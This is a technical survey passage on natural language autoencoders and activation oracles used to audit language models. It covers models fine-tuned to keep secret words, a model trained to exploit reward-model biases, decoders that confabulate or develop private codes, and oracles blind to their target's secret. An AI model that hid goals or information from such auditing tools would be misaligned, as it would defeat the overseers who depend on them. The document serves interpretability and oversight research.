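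Oracles take less compute to run over a transcript if the investigator has a specific question. Their training included runs of up to 50 activations, so 200 windows of that length would cover 10,000 tokens. If the activations, the question and a short answer take 100 tokens per window, the total is about 20,000 tokens, most of them input. A second question would take about 20,000 more.

### Choosing a layer

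A standard NLA works on the layer it was trained for, so covering another layer properly means another training run. The choice of layer affected what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. One such bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. An NLA for a layer just before the midpoint produced text about reward-model bias. Text from NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through, the depth used in the paper's main experiments, often mentioned the individual biases but never the idea that linked them, so an auditor with only that layer would have missed the connection.

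Bazzani and Mossing's multilayer decoder reduces the need for separate runs because its input covers 28 layers. A single oracle can also read activations from several depths. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on activations from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the target model. On classification questions, the oracles did about as well at 33% and 66%, which were not in their training, but much worse at 0% and 10%.

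The choice of layer mattered more than it appeared to in the classification tests. On the three secret-keeping tests, scores fell when Karvonen and colleagues read from 75% of the model's depth instead of 50%. They could compare the layers because they knew the secrets. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can read several layers, which multiplies the compute needed, but can't score the results to find out which layer to trust.

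### When the target model changes

Developers fine-tune models repeatedly, so a decoder is far cheaper if it still works after each update. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that training a new decoder for each fine-tuned copy would cost more than the audit, so it applied existing decoders unchanged to 12 models whose secret word was "moon", "ship" or "snow". The explanations contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. If those positions were independent of one another, an auditor who read the explanations at ten random positions would see the word at least once in 78% to 96% of cases, but would still have to recognise it as the secret. Generating the ten explanations would take about 5,000 output tokens.

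Blasi Núñez and colleagues propose a quick check before reusing an NLA. They run the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts and measure how far the activations have moved:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{\lVert h_{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_{\text{original}} \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Both activations are first rescaled to the same length, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the original model's activations on neutral prompts. A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means a change as large as the usual spread between those prompts. The check needs no decoder. The table gives median shifts and average changes in FVE for 20 secret-word versions of each model:

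| Target | Neutral prompts: shift | Neutral prompts: FVE change | Prompts about the secret: shift | Prompts about the secret: FVE change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.088 | +0.091 | 0.300 | +0.101 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.097 | +0.045 | 0.263 | −0.019 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.101 | +0.048 | 0.516 | −0.045 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.177 | −0.075 | 0.720 | −0.309 |

The largest shift came with the largest loss of FVE, but shift and loss are only loosely related. Gemma 3 27B shifted a lot and its NLA lost little FVE, while Llama's NLA lost about three times as much FVE per unit of shift as any other. Llama's NLA also started with a higher FVE, so even after the loss it reconstructed activations about as well as Qwen's NLA did on the original Qwen model.

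The choice of prompts is a bigger problem for auditors. Fine-tuning moved the activations three to five times as far on prompts about the secret as on neutral ones. An auditor who doesn't know what changed may have only neutral prompts, and for Llama would then estimate the loss at 0.075, when it was 0.309 on the relevant prompts.

These changes were also small. The original NLA was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been trained further on more than 5.5 trillion tokens. The evidence supports keeping a decoder after small updates to the model, but not after a change of that size.

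A shared decoder might reduce the resources needed to support many targets. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a design with one decoder and a separate adapter for each target. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses an adapter to turn one activation of 4,096 numbers into 64 input vectors for a decoder of a different width, which makes the input 64 times as long as a single vector. The first stage of training adjusts only the adapter and directly rewards text inversion, because the frozen decoder has to reproduce the source text. The second stage adjusts the adapter together with LoRA weights in the decoder.

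### When free text is worth the price

Free text is most valuable when an investigator doesn't yet know what to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLA explanations to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English messages in Russian and other languages. The explanations led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. The team examined five transcripts. Explaining even 1,000 tokens would take half a million output tokens, which is practical for a single investigation.

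Whether an NLA is worth using also depends on the alternatives. In the audit of the reward-exploiting Haiku model, AI agents with an NLA could find the root cause without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. But when the agents could search the pretraining data alone, ordinary text search worked well and the NLA added nothing. For comparing two versions of a model, the Activation Difference Lens did better on average than either decoder and needs no training, though Karvonen and colleagues note that tuning its steering strength takes about 100 trial outputs.

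For a specific question, it makes sense to start with the tool that needs the least compute. In an informal test, Karvonen and colleagues had Qwen3-8B describe the film *Her*, and three of its 14 details were false. The oracle flagged three details, two of which were false. Asking Qwen follow-up questions about its own statements worked about as well and required no extra model. A decoder can also answer without writing an explanation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes StateWitness, a system that detects deception by comparing the scores of two fixed answers.

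Free-text decoders are least practical when every token must be checked. For Gemma 3 27B, explaining one activation takes about 2.5 billion times as many multiplications as applying a linear probe to it, because the decoder uses 27 billion parameters for each of 500 tokens, while the probe uses 5,376 once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rule out running NLAs on every token of a large reinforcement-learning run, but think probes or sparse autoencoders might scale that far. A sparse autoencoder with 65,000 features, the size Karvonen and colleagues trained for Qwen3-8B, takes about 3% as much arithmetic per token as Qwen itself. Its features also need labels, and labeling about 60,000 of them cost Karvonen and colleagues roughly $1,000.

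A developer could run a probe on every token and send only the flagged ones to an NLA. If the probe flags one token in 1,000, the overhead is still substantial, because the decoder writes half a token for every token the target processes. At one in 10,000, the overhead falls to about 5%. But the probe flags only what someone has trained it to detect, so this setup would rarely catch the unexpected problems for which free text is most useful.

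## Whether the text comes from the target model or from the decoder

A decoder is worth its cost only if its text contains something that came from the target model. In the example by Li and colleagues, a user asks which country a person named Alice comes from. If the decoder correctly answers "Portugal", the answer could have come from any of three places:

- The target learned in training that Alice is Portuguese, and its activations contain that fact.
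- The sentence mentions that Alice grew up in Lisbon, and the decoder recovers those words from the activations.
- The activations give the decoder only Alice's name, and the decoder learned about her in its own training.

Only the target's own knowledge would be privileged information.

The sources are easier to keep apart in symbols. Let $x$ be the target's input, $\theta$ its weights and $f_\theta(x)$ the activations. The decoder, with weights $\phi$, receives the activations and a question $q$ and produces the answer

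$$a = D_\phi\big(q,\, f_\theta(x)\big)$$

Apart from random sampling, nothing else affects the answer. To show that the answer contains privileged information, a researcher has to show that it depends on $\theta$ in a way that $x$, $q$ and $\phi$ can't account for.

### A test that text alone can pass

Earlier work tested decoders on simple facts, such as a country's currency or a product's maker. Li and colleagues put the same questions to a model that received the target's input as ordinary text but no activations. The table gives the share of correct answers when Llama 3 was both target and decoder. The trained decoder learned from the LatentQA data. The last column gives results from the inversion experiment described below.

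| Task | Trained decoder | Patchscopes | Original text only | Text rebuilt from activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Food and country | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Maker of a product | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
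| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On average, the model given only the text did as well as the trained decoder and much better than Patchscopes. With Ministral in place of Llama, the text-only model did best, scoring 0.68 to the trained decoder's 0.61 and Patchscopes' 0.27.

This benchmark can't show whether the trained decoder used privileged information. A decoder that conveyed the target's knowledge perfectly would score only as well as Llama's knowledge of currencies and athletes allows. The text-only model is also Llama, so it scores about the same. The scores would therefore be about equal whether the decoder found the target's answer in the activations or worked it out again from the input, so a high score is not evidence of privileged information.

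The trained decoder did beat text alone on the two questions about athletes, by a statistically significant seven or eight points. Privileged information could account for this, but the scoring is a simpler explanation. An answer counted only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens. The decoder had learned to answer briefly, whereas an ordinary chat model may use up 20 tokens before it answers.

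### Recovering the input from the activations

The input text can explain a decoder's success only if the decoder can recover that text from the activations. Li and colleagues trained separate models to do this, using 8.8 million passages from a web-search dataset. The reconstructed text scored about 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap, when the models received the activations at every position of an input, but at most 13 when they received a single activation. The models reproduced the phrase "released in the United States on May 2, 2003" word for word from the full set of activations, but gave the date as September 23, 2003, from a single one.

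An ordinary Llama 3 then answered the questions from the text rebuilt from all positions and averaged 0.64, the same as with the original text. With text rebuilt from single activations, the best version averaged about 0.3. Patchscopes scored 0.38 with 32 attempts at each question, but averaged only about 0.1 with one attempt.

Theory also gives a reason to expect inversion to work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) cites a proof that, under mild conditions, no two inputs to a model of this type produce the same sequence of last-layer states. The full sequence of states therefore determines the text exactly, although finding the text may take a lot of computation. The proof does not show that a decoder can recover a whole prompt from one vector.

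These results show that inversion alone could produce the trained decoder's scores, but not that the decoder works this way. To test that, a researcher has to change the earlier text and keep the probed tokens the same. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli et al., 2026) reports this test on cases in which an oracle had correctly explained why a model was about to revise its reasoning. In one case, the model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391. The original reasoning used an algebraic identity, and the edited version checked the last digit instead. The oracle received activations from the same tokens (". Wait,") both times, and its explanation changed from algebra to digits.

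The oracle was clearly using the activations. But the words "units digit" came just before the probed tokens, and attention could have carried them into the activations. Across 15 edited cases, every correct update repeated a keyword from the text just before the probed tokens. The oracle seems to have extracted little from the activations beyond recent text.

The puzzles with missing information support the same conclusion. The target model had written each of 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", both while solving a complete problem and while solving one that lacked a necessary fact. Given the activations from each version, the oracle classified both the same way for 53 of the 54 phrases, though the target may not have detected that a fact was missing.

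In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao and colleagues use inversion deliberately. Their system, AVPO, first writes out the text it recovers from an activation, without access to any question. A separate, frozen model then answers questions from that text alone, so a user can check whether the text supports the answer. If the answer names a country that the recovered text doesn't mention, the second model must have inferred it or supplied it from its own knowledge.

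On questions about passages of up to 64 tokens, AVPO averaged 0.61 for activations from Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier decoder. The size of this lead is hard to judge because the model that scored the answers also supplied the rewards for AVPO's training. After the reward-based training, at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats in 28% of AVPO's texts, up from under 1% before it. Since the questions concern only the source passage, even a perfect score would not show that AVPO's texts contain privileged information.

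### When the target and the decoder know different things

To separate the target's knowledge from the decoder's, a test needs facts that only one of them has learned. Li and colleagues made up 72 people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They fine-tuned target models on 500 short texts about each person, in three versions:

- **Typical facts** fit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket.
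- **Shuffled facts** are real but don't fit. Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing.
- **Fantasy facts** exist nowhere else. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays zephyrball.

The target's input was "My name is" followed by the name. The decoder received the resulting activations and had to complete a phrase such as "The country of origin for". In two further tests, with a larger set of fantasy people, the team also fine-tuned the decoder on the fantasy world. The table gives average accuracy over the six attributes.

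| Target learned | Decoder learned | Text only | Patchscopes | Trained decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical facts | None of these facts | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled facts | None of these facts | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy facts | None of these facts | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fantasy facts | Fantasy facts about other people | not tested | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| None of these facts | Fantasy facts | not tested | 0.37 | 0.27 |

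The trained decoder did twice as well as text alone on typical facts, which looks like privileged information, but its advantage almost disappeared on shuffled facts. Li and colleagues then checked its answers about the target fine-tuned on shuffled facts against the typical facts. The country it gave matched the typical facts 94% of the time and the shuffled facts 3% of the time. If the target had learned that Mohammad Aziz was French, the decoder would usually still answer "Pakistan".

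The natural explanation is that the decoder recovered the name and guessed a country that fits it. But the target was itself a fine-tuned Llama, so its activations may still have contained Llama's old association between the name and Pakistan. Some of the "wrong" answers could then be accurate descriptions of the activations.

Patchscopes kept a higher score on shuffled facts, mostly from sports and board games, but this was probably luck. When Li and colleagues gave an ordinary Llama the same 32 attempts without any activations, it got 19% right on both sports and board games, compared with 24% and 27% for Patchscopes.

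The fantasy facts cannot be guessed from the name, and both decoders scored zero on them. The target model gave these facts about 70% of the time when prompted for them. But a model may retrieve someone's favourite sport only when the prompt requires it, so the activations for "My name is Gravos Brixuna" need not contain "zephyrball". Linear probes on the larger fantasy set averaged 0.25, while random guessing among ten equally common answers would score 0.10, so the activations seem to hold some of the information in a form that is hard to extract.

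Once the decoder had learned about the fantasy world, it scored 0.24 on people absent from its own training, about the same as the probes. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that decoders succeed when their knowledge overlaps with the target's. A more favourable interpretation is that learning which answers exist may have allowed the decoder to put into words what it found in the activations.

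The last row of the table is harder to explain away, because the target was an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on the fantasy people, whereas the decoder had. A faithful decoder would therefore have scored zero, but the trained decoder scored 0.27. It took a name from the activations and added facts that only it had learned. This is direct evidence that a decoder can present its own knowledge as the target's, though it doesn't show how often this happens when both models have the knowledge.

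### Facts that only the target has learned

Karvonen and colleagues addressed this objection with activation oracles. They used PersonaQA, their own version of the test with shuffled facts. Neither the prompt nor the oracles' training contained those facts. Their oracles for open models scored 14%, while untrained copies scored 5%.

Whether 14% is better than guessing depends on how common the answers are. Often only three to five of the 100 people shared an answer, so an oracle that always gave such an answer would be right 3–5% of the time. It would be right more often if it always gave a more common answer. The untrained copy isn't a good measure of guessing, because it hasn't learned to answer questions in this format. Giving the trained oracle another person's activations would measure guessing directly.

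The secret-word game Taboo provides stronger evidence. The secret word is not in the prompt or in the target's fine-tuning data, which contain only hints. Recovering the entire prompt would therefore give an oracle no basis for choosing a secret word such as "moon" over any other word, yet the oracle found the secret word 21% of the time. The test with encoded instructions is weaker evidence of privileged information. The prompt contains the instructions in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, so a decoder that recovered the string could in principle decode it without further information from the target.

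*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* compares three fine-tuned versions of each original model, which had different secret words but received the same user message. At the tokens of that message, inversion (recovering the input text from the hidden states) would yield the same text for all three versions, so it can't explain why a decoder names "moon" for one and "snow" for another. Such a comparison also has to count how often the decoder names "moon" for the "snow" version, because some words, such as "book", appear for many models with other secrets.

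Even Li and colleagues found a little transfer between models with different knowledge. In one test, they gave the target a list of a person's shuffled facts followed by "Their name is", while the decoder had learned the typical facts about the same people. Given activations from the target's last layers, the decoder produced part of the right name in up to 14% of cases, but never the full name. They explain that the target was about to write the first name, and that a decoder built from the same Llama model could finish that computation. The first name still came from the target, but the logit lens could also have revealed it without a second model.

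The objection therefore holds for particular benchmarks and many individual answers, but not for decoders in general, because some oracles do convey facts that exist only in the target's weights. A user still can't tell from an answer alone whether it contains such a fact.

### An oracle that misses its own target's secret

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) found that an oracle trained on the secret-keeping model itself did worse than one trained on the original model.

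Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to play Taboo with five secret words: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book". Some versions gave hints, while others refused to discuss the secret. They then trained an oracle on the activations of each version. The table gives the results for the versions that gave hints and were trained only on the game.

| Oracle trained on | Named the secret word | Named the word or a close associate |
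|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A version with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| A version with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

Every oracle did worse on the versions that refused, and the differences were smaller, but training on the same secret still gave no reliable advantage.

Each oracle's blind spot was specific to the secret word of the model it was trained on. When a target had two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. An oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse. General damage to the oracle's abilities can't explain this pattern.

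The oracle's own hidden states also encoded the secret word, since a linear probe on them near the end of the network identified it far more often than chance. But the oracle didn't write the word and was often confident in another one, so low confidence would not have warned an auditor. When Bersia and Gaintseva switched off the oracle's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23, the secret word became more probable again. Switching it off in early layers didn't help.

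The paper describes its oracles in two ways, and each suggests a different plausible cause of this blind spot. The main text describes the oracle as a fine-tuned copy of the model it reads, so it could have inherited that model's learned habit of never writing "leaf". The appendix describes each oracle as an adapter on ordinary Qwen3-8B, with only the training activations coming from the secret-keeping model. In that case there was no habit to inherit, and the oracle must have learned to ignore the word.

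Its training could easily have taught it to do so. Fine-tuning leaves a trace of "leaf" in many of the target's activations, even when the topic is unrelated. The oracle's training questions are about other things, such as the surrounding text or the sentiment of a review, so "leaf" is almost never the right answer. An oracle that responded to the trace would make mistakes, and training would teach it to ignore the trace. The effect of switching off the oracle's own fine-tuning fits this explanation better than inheritance, but Bersia and Gaintseva have not identified the exact mechanism.

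Sharing the target's weights can therefore help or hinder a decoder. A copy of the target represents "leaf" in a similar way, whereas a decoder from another model family may be unable to use the target's hidden states. But the copy may also share the target's tendency to avoid writing the word. The more closely a decoder's training matches one target, the more likely the decoder is to treat that target's constant features as normal.

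An auditor could guard against this by comparing the answers of an oracle trained on an earlier version of the target with those of an oracle trained on the current version. But if the target acquired its secret in its original training, there may be no clean earlier version to use. The evidence comes from one model and five artificial secrets, so it doesn't show how common such blind spots are.

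An oracle can produce answers on topics that its target model avoids. Jakkli and colleagues asked oracles built from Qwen3 about such topics, including the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Training as an oracle seemed to have loosened the censorship. But the oracles sometimes gave more information when they received no activations, so their answers were coming from their own weights and were not evidence of information that the target held but did not output.

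### Four controls

A sound test needs four controls, one of which is running the oracle without activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends this control as a standard check, together with tasks on which text inversion can't help. Each control changes a different part of $D_\phi(q, f_\theta(x))$. Suppose the target has learned that Alice is Portuguese, the decoder has learned that she is Norwegian, and the input is only "My name is Alice".

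| Control | What the decoder receives | Expected answer | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | The input as ordinary text, and the question | Norway | How far the input and the decoder's own knowledge go |
| Question only | The question without activations | A guess | What the question gives away |
| Shuffled activation | Activations from a sentence about someone else | That person's country | Whether the answer follows the activations |
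| Different knowledge | Alice's real activations | Portugal, if the decoder conveys the target's knowledge | Whose knowledge the answer contains |

**A text-only baseline** needs all the text that the activations could reveal, including the words before the probed tokens. In a study of why a model revises its reasoning, Jakkli and colleagues judged about 10% of the oracle's answers to be both correct and specific. About 5% remained after they removed the cases that a language model could also solve from the preceding text. A fair comparison also requires giving the decoder enough input. Bauer and colleagues recommend activations from at least 20 tokens when the relevant information is spread over a passage.

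A question-only control gives the decoder the question without the hidden states, to catch answers that the question's wording suggests. When Li and colleagues asked about New Zealand's currency and added that it "must be" the shekel, the trained decoder agreed. Heima's decoders also receive the question, but the first version of the Heima paper has no question-only control.

A **shuffled-activation** test gives the decoder activations from another prompt. Removing the activations may make the decoder behave oddly, because its training always included them, but swapping them keeps the input format normal. If the answer stays the same, it doesn't depend on what the activations contain. If the answer changes, it may still be based only on text recovered from the activations, as it was when the oracle switched from algebra to digits.

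**Different knowledge.** This is the only one of the four that can separate the target's knowledge from the decoder's. It should check that the decoder can state facts that only the target has learned, and that it doesn't attribute to the target facts that only the decoder has learned. Fine-tuning is one way to create the difference. Li and colleagues also suggest using models whose training data end at different dates, or choosing questions that the two models already answer differently. If the decoder switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations, that is good evidence that the answer came from the target.

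A failure on this last control is informative only if the activations contain the fact. A linear probe on the same activations can help check this. Without one, a score of zero could mean that the decoder failed to extract "zephyrball" from them or that the target model hadn't yet retrieved it.

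## What reconstructing the activation proves

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has a built-in test of its decoder's text, in which a reconstructor rebuilds the activation from that text alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must carry information about it. A high reconstruction score therefore rules out generic text that would fit any activation equally well, but it doesn't show that the text is true.

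### Four false sentences with a perfect score

Suppose a target model processes four texts and its activations have only two numbers each. After training, the decoder and the reconstructor behave like this:

| Text the target processed | Activation | Decoder's sentence | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A river in Austria | (1, 0) | "A football match in Portugal" | (1, 0) |
| A river in Portugal | (0, 1) | "A football match in Austria" | (0, 1) |
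| A football match in Austria | (−1, 0) | "A river in Portugal" | (−1, 0) |
| A football match in Portugal | (0, −1) | "A river in Austria" | (0, −1) |

Each sentence gets both the subject and the country wrong, yet the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1. Reconstruction succeeds because the decoder always uses the same sentence for the same activation, and the reconstructor has learned the pairs. Four sentences can be matched with four activations in 24 ways, all of which give an FVE of 1, but only one of them makes every sentence true.

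True but general sentences score lower. If the decoder writes "A river" for the first two activations and "A football match" for the other two, the reconstructor can do no better than return the midpoint of each pair. The squared error and the FVE are then both 0.5.

The same trick works for any number of texts. Let $\pi$ be a rule that swaps texts around one to one. If the decoder writes $\pi(z)$ wherever it used to write $z$, a new reconstructor $R'$ can undo the change:

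$$R'(\pi(z)) = R(z)$$

Every rebuilt activation and the loss stay the same, so something other than the reconstruction loss must be keeping the text close to the truth. That is mainly the summaries used in the warm start and the penalty for drifting from their style.

This happened with the NLA that learned from deliberately false summaries. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that in the warm start, this NLA's reconstructor reached an FVE of only 0.33 using Claude's false summaries, compared with 0.61 for a reconstructor using normal ones. By the end of reinforcement learning, the two NLAs rebuilt activations almost equally well, although over 99% of the claims from the NLA trained on false summaries were still false.

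### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argued in October 2026 that the fault lies in the test itself. One of their examples is an explanation with two claims, that the state responds to apologetic words such as "sorry" and that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first claim may be all the reconstructor needs to find the right activation. An auditor cares about the second, but it affects the score only if its wording shifts the rebuilt vector. If the second claim were instead that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score might hardly change.

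*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* concludes that reconstruction tests whether an explanation picks out the right activation, but not whether it describes that activation correctly. In the paper's experiments on Anthropic's four released NLAs, a language model that saw only an explanation picked the source text's true continuation from ten candidates 97–99% of the time. But when a judge compared the explanations' claims with the source text, the text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of them.

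A reconstruction score can't establish that an explanation is true, but the explanation can still be true because the decoder learned to write true things during its warm start.

The reconstruction score supports the link between a sentence and an activation for one particular reconstructor, so even a plain claim about the input needs a separate check. Šekrst and Geld propose reporting the identifying and descriptive parts of an explanation separately, so that readers can see which part the score supports. This overestimates the test, because the identifying part can itself be false, as in "A football match in Portugal", which identifies its activation perfectly through a detail that is wrong.

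Their practical objection is harder to answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating explanations as hypotheses and testing them by other means. That works when a model answers in the wrong language, because someone can check the training data. But there may be no other test for a hidden goal in a deployed model. Šekrst and Geld suggest that users should at least assume uncheckable claims are wrong as often as checkable ones. This is a sensible precaution, but no one has measured how the two error rates are related.

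### Anthropic's checks on its own explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether explanations hide a code in their wording, which is one way text could help the reconstructor while misleading a reader. They rewrote explanations without changing their meaning and measured how much FVE fell. Paraphrasing, shuffling the bullet points and translating the text into French each lowered FVE only a little, and the drop didn't grow over training. Removing contradictory claims or cutting the text to two or three sentences lowered FVE much more, but those changes also remove content.

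An outside test of the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B supports this. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* found that the reconstruction score kept 89% of its value after a paraphrase, 83% after synonyms replaced some of the words, and only 4% after the content words were masked.

These results make a code in synonyms or word order unlikely, but they can't rule out a code in the meaning. In the example with four sentences, a French translation of "A football match in Portugal" would still lead a bilingual reconstructor to (1, 0).

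Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how often the explanations are true by running the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and having Claude Haiku 4.5 judge each claim it could check. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that this NLA's accuracy was 64% for themes, 28% for named people, places and other entities, and 24% for details. For a text about a historical dynasty, an explanation may get the dynasty right but name a king the text never mentions.

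The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often a claim about the final token appeared at the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more often true. But the ten explanations aren't independent, because they come from the same decoder and from activations that share much of their content. A mistake the decoder makes for every text of a certain kind would recur too.

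The most direct test of reconstruction as a truth check was to delete one claim at a time. On average, deleting a true claim worsened reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy, so the effect of deleting a single claim is weak evidence of whether it's true.

Šekrst and Geld read this as evidence that the score measures how close a claim is to the truth. A measure of truth itself would treat all false claims alike, whereas a false claim can still help the reconstructor if it is nearly right. This also helps explain why false claims stayed about as frequent throughout training. The wrong king's name still helps the reconstructor by indicating that the text is about a dynasty, so dropping the name would lower the score unless the decoder wrote something more useful in its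 place. Every claim in the deletion test was about the input text, so the results may not apply to claims about what the model was thinking.

### Padding and private codes

*Train the Model, Not the Reader*, from July 2026, changes claims instead of deleting them. Its audit replaces one claim $c$ in an explanation $z$ with a false alternative and measures the drop in the reconstruction score $\tilde r$, which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match:

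$$\Delta\tilde r(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

Here $z_{\neg c}$ is the explanation with that one claim changed. If the drop exceeds a threshold, the paper calls the claim grounded, meaning that the reconstruction depends on it. The edits have to change only the claim. One language model that wrote them often changed the surrounding words too, which made claims look about seven times as grounded as they were.

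With a more careful editor, the audit covered 1,517 specific claims from the released Qwen2.5-7B decoder. The explanations scored 0.84, but only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, and 4.2% at 0.02. The true share is probably higher, because the test isn't very sensitive. A related test, run as a control, detected only 28% of the topics that the activation was known to encode.

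Most of the details therefore seem to be padding that the reconstructor doesn't use. The decoder may invent them because it has learned to write details but the activation doesn't contain the real ones. Linear probes on single activations recovered specific facts about 6% of the time after correction for chance, compared with about 18% for the general topic. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

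A false detail is more worrying when the reconstruction does depend on it, because the detail then works as a code. To look for codes, the paper used small models trained on made-up stories in which every fact is known. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The decoder described "Mia at the market carrying a mirror" and said she then paints and finds a shell. This explanation scored 0.94.

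| Word in the explanation | True word | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false words and hardly at all on the true one. "Paint" is the clearest case. The activation came from a point before the story mentioned any activity, so it couldn't have encoded what Mia would do next, and the decoder was using the word to convey something else.

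Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. The paper confirmed them by switching to a second reconstructor that had not been trained on this decoder's texts. For the kinds of words that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims stayed grounded. The second reconstructor could interpret the same sentences but had not learned their private meanings.

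These runs don't show that large NLAs use codes. The small decoder had learned to fill in all five facts about each story, including two that the target hadn't reached, so it had more words than it needed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues haven't seen their warm-started NLAs degenerate into codes, but they think this would probably happen with enough training. An independent reconstructor would be a stronger check than paraphrasing, because it can expose a code in the text's meaning as well as in its wording.

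### Flow-NLA: rewarding more than the average

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed flat on Claude models, but *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, from September 2026, found that it rose. Its team reran the standard recipe on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. As FVE rose, so did an index that combines unsupported claims with writing defects such as contradictions and filler, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 respectively. Both were measured over the course of training, so they could rise together without one causing the other. The models and judges differ from Anthropic's, so both findings may be right.

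The explanations became more informative at the same time. The team paired similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked a language model who lent the book, giving it the explanation of either the right text or the other one. Which explanation the model received made more difference as training went on, mostly because the other text's explanation became more misleading, and less because the right one became more helpful.

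The team's proposed remedy starts from the weakness of the squared error mentioned earlier: the best single guess for a text $z$ is the average $\mu(z)$ of all activations that fit it. For activations of length 1, the expected error of that guess is

$$1 - \lVert \mu(z) \rVert^2$$

The paper requires the guess to have length 1 as well, which changes the formula to $2 - 2\lVert\mu(z)\rVert$ but leads to the same conclusion.

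In the example with four activations, the true sentence "A river" leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1) as possibilities. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), so the error falls from 1 to 0.5. The sentence "Something in Austria" is also true, but it leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0), whose average is (0, 0). The error stays at 1, as if the decoder had written nothing. Both sentences rule out half of the possibilities, but only the first is rewarded. A better reconstructor couldn't fix this, because a single point can't represent "either far left or far right".

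Flow-NLA replaces the reconstructor with one that models the whole distribution of activations compatible with a text. It borrows the method behind many image generators:

1. Random noise $\epsilon$ blurs the activation, giving $x = a h + b\epsilon$ with $a^2 + b^2 = 1$.
2. The reconstructor receives the blurred vector and the decoder's text, and estimates the noise.
3. The decoder's reward is higher the more accurate this estimate is, added up over many levels of noise.

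In symbols, with $\hat\epsilon$ for the estimate and $\lambda = \log(a^2/b^2)$ for the ratio of signal to noise, the reward is

$$R(h,z) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\int_{-8}^{8} \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\,\lVert \epsilon - \hat\epsilon(x,\lambda,z)\rVert^2\, d\lambda$$

Up to a term that doesn't depend on the text, this is a lower bound on the log-probability of the activation given the text.

Suppose noise has moved the Austrian river from (1, 0) to (0.55, 0.5). At the noise level in the paper's illustration, the reconstructor should give the Austrian river a probability of 51% and the Portuguese river 44%. With the text "Something in Austria", it can rule out the Portuguese river and raise the Austrian one to over 95%. This improves the estimate of the noise, so the decoder gets credit for a sentence that earned no credit under the squared error. The credit averages about $\log 2$ over all cases, which is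 the value of ruling out half of the possibilities.

The table compares the two methods on the same target models. The middle columns show how accurately a language model answered questions about the source text when given only the explanation.

| Target | Unsupported claims, standard | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Questions answered, standard | Questions answered, Flow-NLA | Writing defects, standard | Writing defects, Flow-NLA |
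|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% | 1.50 | 0.75 |

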